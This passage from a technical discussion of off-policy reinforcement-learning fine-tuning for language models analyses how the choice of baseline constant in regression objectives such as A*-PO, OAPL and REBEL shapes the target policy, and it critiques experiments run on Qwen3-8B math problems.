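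Their analysis covers regressions in which the constant stays fixed while the policy changes. Write $A$ for the reward minus that constant. Training then tries to bring $\log(\pi/q)$ to $A/\beta$ for every response. If the constant is wrong, no policy can do this, because the probabilities have to add up to one. With $\rho = \pi/q$ for a whole response, the best compromise satisfies

$$\log \rho + \tau \rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

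where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the exact constant, $\tau$ is zero and the target is the exponential one. If the constant is too low, $\tau$ is positive. For large advantages, $\rho$ then grows roughly in proportion to $A/\beta$ instead of exponentially. If the constant is too high, $\tau$ is negative and the equation amplifies large advantages.

The table gives the target's success rate for two problems with $\beta = 0.5$ and rewards of 1 and 0. The older model solves one of them 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time:

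| Constant | Target from 1% | Target from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value | 6.9% | 88% |
| Average reward | 6.0% | 83% |
| Average reward minus $\beta$ | 2.2% | 73% |

Sakhi and colleagues apply this to A\*-PO and OAPL, two methods that estimate $c(x)$ from the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ in a group of responses. They prove that with a finite group, this estimate makes $\tau$ negative. But in practice, both methods use a much larger $\beta$ to calculate the constant than to weight the log-ratio, which brings the constant close to the average reward and makes $\tau$ positive. On this account, the methods are cautious because of the larger $\beta$, which had looked like a practical fix. Sakhi and colleagues propose using the average reward minus $\beta$ as the constant instead, which guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1.

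They tested this on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems and groups of four responses. With samples 32 updates old, their version stayed stable at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL lost entropy and accuracy at the small values. At lags of 128 and 256 updates, their version also reached higher accuracy than OAPL, whose entropy either collapsed or grew erratically.

The test supports a lower constant, but it doesn't establish why OAPL works in practice. The OAPL runs used the same $\beta$ in both places, so they didn't test the setting that supposedly explains its success. The collapse also has a simpler explanation. At $\beta = 0.001$, if one response in four is correct, OAPL's constant is about 0.9986. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.0014 and each wrong one gets −0.9986, so training mainly lowers the probability of wrong responses. With the new constant, the advantages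 are 0.751 and −0.249. Almost all of that change comes from using the average reward, and subtracting $\beta$ accounts for only 0.001.

Even with a negative $\tau$, the target can be less extreme than the exact one. For the problem with a 50% success rate, OAPL's theoretical estimate with groups of four and $\beta = 0.5$ gives a target of about 83%, below the exact 88%. The group estimate shrinks the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers, and this outweighs the amplification from the negative $\tau$.

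Cao and colleagues reach a similar recommendation by a different argument. They show that lowering the baseline by a constant $\delta$ is the same as adding maximum likelihood training on the old samples with weight $\delta$, which keeps the policy near text that the data cover. Their guarantee for the unshifted update requires data that cover every policy the network can represent, but with the shift the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. The shift moves the optimum slightly, but the $\delta$ in their proof shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

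The pessimism explanation doesn't apply to every ratio-free method. REBEL compares responses using the current policy's log-ratios, so it has no fixed constant that could be wrong, and its loss is zero exactly at the exponential target. If REBEL is stable on old samples at a small $\beta$, pessimism in the target can't be the reason. Comparing REBEL, OAPL with its two $\beta$ values, and the average-reward version at the same lags would test the explanation better than the experiments so far.
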